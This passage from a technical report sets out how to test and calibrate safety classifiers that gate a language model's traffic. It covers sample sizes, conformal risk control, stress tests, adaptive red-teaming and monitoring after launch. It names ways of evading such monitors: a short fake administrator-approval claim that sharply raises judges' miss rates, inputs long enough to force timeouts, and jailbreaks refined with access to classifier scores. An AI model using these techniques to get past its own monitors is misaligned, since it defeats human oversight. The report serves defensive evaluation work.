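| Stress tests | Misses on long, multi-turn, translated or reformatted inputs | 500 harmful cases, rewritten in each form | At most 16 misses per form |
| Adaptive testing | Deliberate evasion | Skilled testers with a stated budget | No method that works on most forbidden requests |
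| Whole pipeline | Software faults and timeouts | Replayed cases and deliberate faults | Both limits hold for the complete system |
| Silent running | Differences between test data and live traffic | At least a week of traffic | At most about 460 false flags per million exchanges |
| Drift checks | Changes after launch | Stored cases and daily flag counts | No trigger for revalidation |

### How many cases a pass requires

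By the 3/n rule, zero errors on about 6,000 harmless cases supports the 0.05% limit, and zero errors on about 60 harmful cases supports the 5% limit. But good gates often fail tests that allow no errors. The last column below assumes a gate with true error rates of 2% on harmful cases and 0.025% on harmless ones. In every row, passing the test gives 95% confidence that the gate is within the limit.

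| Limit | Cases | Errors allowed | Chance that the good gate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses under 5% | 59 | 0 | 30% |
| Misses under 5% | 208 | 5 | 76% |
| Misses under 5% | 500 | 16 | 97% |
| False flags under 0.05% | 6,000 | 0 | 22% |
| False flags under 0.05% | 40,000 | 12 | 79% |

A developer whose good gate fails may be tempted to draw new cases and try again. Retesting undermines the test, because a gate exactly at the limit would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten attempts.

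Testing the gate on harmless cases takes little work, because the operator can run it on 40,000 recent exchanges and have reviewers read only the flagged ones, perhaps 14 in all.

Harmful cases are far more expensive. With invented prices of $30 an hour for labellers, who take a minute per exchange, and $100 an hour for experts, who take half an hour to write a case, 500 of them would cost:

| Method | Work | Cost |
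|---|---|---|
| Label random traffic | 5 million exchanges, 83,000 hours | $2.5 million |
| Label traffic that another detector picks out | 62,500 exchanges, 1,040 hours | $31,000 |
| Have experts write cases | 500 cases, 250 hours | $25,000 |

Only the random sample independently measures harm on the service. The second row assumes a detector that picks out 1% of traffic and finds 80 of every 100 harmful exchanges. If the gate misses 3% of those 80 and 40% of the other 20, the test will show a miss rate of 3% when the true rate is 10.4%. Cases from experts may not match how real users ask for the same things.

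Most operators will have to use the two methods that need fewer resources. They should report the results separately, as miss rates on those collections rather than on live traffic.

### Agreement on labels and unseen sources

A limit on misses means little if people can't agree on which exchanges are harmful. To check, two people separately label the same cases using the written policy. Researchers often summarise their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

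κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here a is the share of cases on which the two agree, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each labels 20% of cases harmful and they agree on 90%, c is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and κ is 0.69.

The cases should include many close to the policy's boundary. On ordinary traffic, two people who each marked 1 exchange in 10,000 as harmful would agree on more than 99.9% of exchanges even if they never marked the same one.

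Disagreement about labels can easily exceed the error the operator wants to measure. When Hu had two strong models relabel safety datasets, each disagreed with about 6% of the labels, which is more than the 5% error allowance. Ray cites another analysis of gates for agents that found only moderate agreement about risk. If the disputes cluster around one rule, the developer should rewrite that rule and have people label new cases.

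Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures how well the training method works on unfamiliar sources. But each round trains a different classifier, and the developer will deploy none of them. The developer should therefore also keep some sources unused until the final version is ready, then test it on them. One source isn't enough, since the accuracy gaps that Fomin measured ranged from 1 to 25 points depending on the dataset.

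### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a way to choose a threshold that keeps the average error below a target. For misses, the operator needs n harmful cases that the gate hasn't trained on, called calibration cases. The operator then picks the highest threshold for which

(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target

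With 500 cases and a target of 5%, the rule allows 24 misses, because 25/501 is 4.99% and 26/501 is 5.19%.

The extra 1 stands for the next harmful case. The 500 existing scores divide the scale into 501 intervals, and if the next case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall into any of them. The threshold is the 25th-lowest score, so 25 of the intervals lie below it, and the next case has a 25/501 chance of getting through.

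The method needs no assumptions about how the scores are distributed, and it works even if the gate is badly calibrated. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried it on a model that outlines polyps in medical images, with a target of 10% for the share of each polyp that the model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%. Each split drew its calibration and test images from the same pool, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but doesn't test what happens when the inputs change.

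The guarantee applies to the average over many possible calibration sets. With 24 misses in 500, there is a 47% chance that the true miss rate is above 5%, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 7%. An operator who wants 95% confidence in this particular threshold can allow at most 16 misses, as in the table of sample sizes. The guarantee also covers only one threshold for one gate. If a developer uses the same 500 cases to pick the best of ten gates, the winner may have scored best by chance.

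With too few calibration cases, the only threshold that satisfies the rule blocks everything. Even with no misses, the lowest target that n cases allow is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% target requires at least 19 cases. Ray applied the method to 23 judges with 35 harmful items, using half for calibration and half for testing. At a 5% target, every judge had to block everything, however accurate it was, because the lowest possible target even with 18 calibration cases is 1/19, or 5.3%. At a 10% target, one judge missed about 1% of harmful items but blocked 78% of harmless ones.

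A gate on an agent needs even more harmful cases. If the agent takes 50 actions and the operator wants at most a 5% chance of a harmful one getting through, a simple approach is to divide the 5% by 50 and allow a 0.1% miss rate per action, which takes at least 999 harmful cases. Ray notes that calibrating on whole runs instead of single actions avoids this division.

The operator also has to meet the limit on false flags, which requires a high enough threshold. If the miss limit requires a threshold of at most 0.62 and the false-flag limit requires at least 0.71, no threshold meets both, and the developer needs a better classifier.

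An operator cannot combine the two limits into one weighted cost under this method, because it assumes that lowering the threshold never increases the error. A lower threshold reduces misses but adds false flags, so it can raise or lower the weighted cost, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can then fail badly. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the theory to such costs and to systems with several settings, such as a cascade with two thresholds. The strength of the guarantee then depends on how much the error changes when one case is added to or removed from the calibration set.

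### When live cases differ from the calibration cases

The guarantee assumes that future harmful cases resemble the calibration cases, so it can fail badly if the kinds of harmful case change. A change in the base rate doesn't affect it, because the calculation uses only harmful cases.

If the operator knows how the mix has changed, weights can correct for it. Suppose 400 of the 500 calibration cases are short chats and 100 are agent logs, and the gate misses 8 of the chats and 16 of the logs. That is 24 misses, so the threshold passes. But if half of the harmful cases in live traffic are agent logs, each log should count 2.5 times and each chat 0.625 times. The weighted calculation for the next agent log is

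(8 × 0.625 + 16 × 2.5 + 2.5) / (400 × 0.625 + 100 × 2.5 + 2.5) = 9.5%

The threshold fails and has to come down.

Operators rarely know the weights in advance. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating them with a classifier that distinguishes old inputs from new ones, which requires no new labels, but they leave a full study of estimated weights to later work. The correction assumes that the same input would still get the same label, so it can't handle a new policy. It also can't help with a kind of harm that is missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to give more weight. If a tenth of harmful requests were of that kind and the gate missed them all, a 5% miss rate would become 14.5%.

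Attackers deliberately break the assumption. Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator approval to the text that judges read. With the threshold at 0.5, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. Testing can show that some attack adds at least a certain amount to the miss rate, but it can't establish the most that any attack could add. An operator would need that maximum to restore the guarantee by calibrating to a lower miss rate. For example, calibrating to 2% instead of 5% would work if no attack could add more than 3 points.

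### User groups and stress tests

Proving the 0.05% limit for each group of users would take at least 6,000 harmless exchanges per group, and small groups may take months to produce that many. A looser limit of 1% still catches the worst cases, such as a gate that blocks most biologists. If the gate flags at most two of 930 harmless exchanges from each of ten groups, the operator can be 95% confident that every group's false-flag rate is under 1%. A gate that flags 0.05% of each group's harmless exchanges would pass all ten tests about 89% of the time.

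For stress tests, the developer can use software to bury the 500 harmful cases in long documents, spread them over several turns, translate them, or turn them into agent logs. People should check a sample, because a bad translation may no longer be harmful. The developer should also rewrite harmless cases in these ways. Otherwise a probe that uses the highest token score could pass every test on long inputs and still flag nearly half of long ordinary traffic, as one of Google's did.

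Testing every combination is usually too much work. Four lengths, three turn counts, ten languages and four formats make 480 combinations. A developer who starts from one combination and changes one feature at a time needs only 18 tests, but those tests would not reveal a gate that handles long English documents and short Swahili messages yet fails on long Swahili documents. The developer should also test the combinations that are common on the service or easy for an attacker to choose.

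### Adaptive testing with a budget

A report that testers failed to evade a gate means little unless it describes how hard they tried. It should state how many people took part, their skills, how many hours and queries they used, what they knew about the gate, and whether the operator would ban them for suspicious requests.

If no tester succeeds in 400 hours, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one success every 133 hours, assuming success is equally likely in every hour. That assumption is usually too optimistic, because testers learn as they go. In Anthropic's public challenge, all the complete successes came in the last two of seven days.

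Testing is more productive per hour when testers have more information about the gate. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers direct access to classifier scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Real attackers usually don't have the scores, so a gate that withstands such a test has some margin of safety against them.

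Measuring how much effort it takes to beat a safeguard also shows progress even when every system can still be beaten. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time the UK's AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, but the institute could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

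### The whole pipeline

Faults in the surrounding software can push the error rate over its limit even if the classifier makes no mistakes. If the gate times out on 0.1% of requests and the software blocks all unchecked requests, the service wrongly blocks twice as many harmless requests as the limit allows. If the software passes unchecked requests instead, the miss rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, unless attackers learn to cause timeouts, for example by sending very long inputs.

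The developer should run the complete production system with deliberate faults: a gate that stops responding, a gate that returns a malformed verdict, and an answer that is already on the user's screen when the flag arrives. In a cascade, the stages share one limit on missed harmful exchanges. If that limit is about 5% and the first stage misses 2%, the second can miss at most 3.1% of the rest.

### Silent running

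Silent running is a shadow deployment like the one Anthropic used for its production cascade: the gate scores live traffic without affecting users.

In the example, a gate at both limits would produce about 595 flags a day for reviewers to check. Testing for a week or more is better than testing for a single day because traffic changes at weekends and one customer's automated requests can produce hundreds of nearly identical flags.

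Silent running tests well for false positives but is unlikely to reveal misses. A gate at the limit lets through five harmful exchanges among nearly a million harmless ones, so a reviewer who read 10,000 randomly chosen exchanges that the gate passed would have only about a 5% chance of finding a harmful one. Reviewers can look just below the threshold, where misses may be more common, but they won't find all the misses there.

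Silent running can't show how people or agents react to a block. Ray found attacks on an agent that succeeded only with the gate in place. After silent running, the operator should let the gate act on a small share of traffic and compare the results with those from the remaining traffic before using it everywhere.

### When to test again

Daily flag counts reveal a rise in false positives much better than a rise in misses. If the false positive rate doubled, flags would jump from about 595 a day to about 1,095. If the miss rate doubled, they would fall from 595 to 590, which is well within normal variation. To detect a rise in misses, the operator needs to rerun stored harmful cases regularly. These reruns can show whether the system has changed, but not whether attackers have found new methods.

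Some events should lead to new tests without waiting for an alarm.

| Trigger | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or updated monitored model | Reset the threshold, then rerun the harmful cases, adaptive testing, the pipeline test and silent running |
| Retrained gate | Everything except labeller agreement |
| Changed policy | Everything, starting with new labels |
| New product, language or input format | Stress tests, false positives by group, silent running |
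| Successful evasion | Adaptive testing around the method, then false positives after the fix |
| Unexpected change in daily flags | False positives by group, and a check for changed inputs |

Replacing the monitored model affects probes most, because their weights may not fit the new model's activations. It can also affect a guard model that reads answers, because the new model may write in a different style.

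Frequent updates make full revalidation impractical. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that adds newly found jailbreaks to the training data and updates its classifiers every 24 hours. Retraining can give a classifier different weaknesses, so one version's test results may not hold for the next. A workable compromise is to run the automatic tests on every version and the tests that need people at set intervals.

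*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops and a literature review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists the best timing for monitoring as an open question and describes best practices as still at an early stage.

### What published guidance asks for

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes a five-step process. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough. The institute recommends that outside parties either gather the evidence or review it.

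Clymer and colleagues turn a similar process into a safety case, a structured argument that risk is below a stated level. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer plots how many requests each tester fulfils against the time spent. Testers learn when the system would have banned them but keep their access, because bans would interrupt the search for weaknesses. For each such ban, the developer adds the time it would take to get a new account.

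The developer then estimates whether the extra effort would deter enough people to keep the expected harm below the level. After launch, testing continues, and the developer must correct the system within a set period (one month in the example) once the estimated risk approaches the level. This method links a gate's errors to actual harm, which a miss rate alone does not do, but the estimate depends on experts' judgements of how much time attackers would spend.

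GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations, including reporting false positives on harmless prompts and assessing safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model.

| Test | AI Security Institute, five-step summary | Clymer and colleagues, outline of the case | GovAI, seven recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
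| Policy and labeller agreement | Requirements only | Representative requests only | No |
| Whole sources held out | No | No | No |
| False positives | No | No | Yes, but not by user group |
| Stress tests by form of input | No | No | No |
| Adaptive testing | Yes | Yes, measured in time | Yes |
| Whole pipeline | Optional | Yes, with bans tested separately | Each major deployment |
| Silent running | No | No | No |
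| Reassessment | Yes | Yes, with a deadline | Yes, after new findings |

All three focus on misuse, so they cover attackers well but ordinary users less well. An operator could follow the institute's five steps and still have a gate that blocks a tenth of harmless traffic.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure and for monitoring after release, but it sets no error rates for individual classifiers.

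Ray proposes a reporting standard better suited to gates. Developers would state the policy, the information the gate can rely on, the target rates for misses and wrongful blocks, whether an agent can see that the gate has blocked it, which population the calibration cases represent, and any allowance for attacks.

NIST's other recent work covers related problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft method for combining several tests into a custom assessment, which an operator could use to organise a test sequence like this one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the newest draft in November. That draft covers studies of how much AI adds to what people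 can do. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the US government's current term for AI.) Such studies could help an operator estimate how much harm a miss would do, but they don't measure how often a gate misses.

### Validating first or launching wide

The strongest reason to launch a gate before all the tests are complete is that delay can leave people unprotected. Suppose a live service has no gate and validation takes 30 days, during which 3,000 harmful exchanges get through. A hastily built gate that catches 80% of harmful exchanges and flags 2% of harmless ones would stop 2,400 of the 3,000 and wrongly block about 600,000 harmless exchanges. Launching early is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 250 times as bad as a wrongful block. If the gate sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them, and wrongly doing so is a twentieth as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold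 falls to 12.5 times.

Many operators don't face this choice. If the monitored model is new, the operator can delay its release until the gate is ready, although users then wait longer for the model's benefits. If an older gate is already running, the operator can run the new one alongside it without acting on the new gate's outputs, so users keep the protection they had.

When the operator has a real choice and the harm is severe, it is reasonable to launch with a low threshold and narrow the gate later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This approach accepts more false positives, so it justifies postponing only the tests that measure them. The operator still needs harmful cases and adaptive testing before launch, because a gate with a low threshold can still miss disguised requests. The operator will need the same harmful cases later to check that narrowing the gate hasn't let more harm through.

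Launching a gate widely can also distort the data used to decide whether to narrow it. If the gate blocks most biologists and they leave the service, the measured false positive rate falls even though the gate hasn't improved. The operator should therefore store a sample of traffic from before the launch, where privacy rules allow it, and measure false positives on that sample.

A harder objection is that some harms are too rare to supply enough test cases, however well the operator plans. If only 20 examples of a harm are known and the gate catches them all, the operator can claim a miss rate below about 14%, but not below 5%. The operator can still use the gate with a lower threshold or more human review, but should report the 14% figure.

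Test sets also become less useful as developers train on them and attackers change their methods. Keeping the test data private solves part of the problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that hides its test data from developers to prevent contamination, starting with models that handle images in fields such as genomics. An operator can do the same on a smaller scale by keeping the approval cases away from the people who train the gate and regularly adding new ones. If the developers use a failed case to fix the gate, that case becomes training data and must be replaced before the next approval test.
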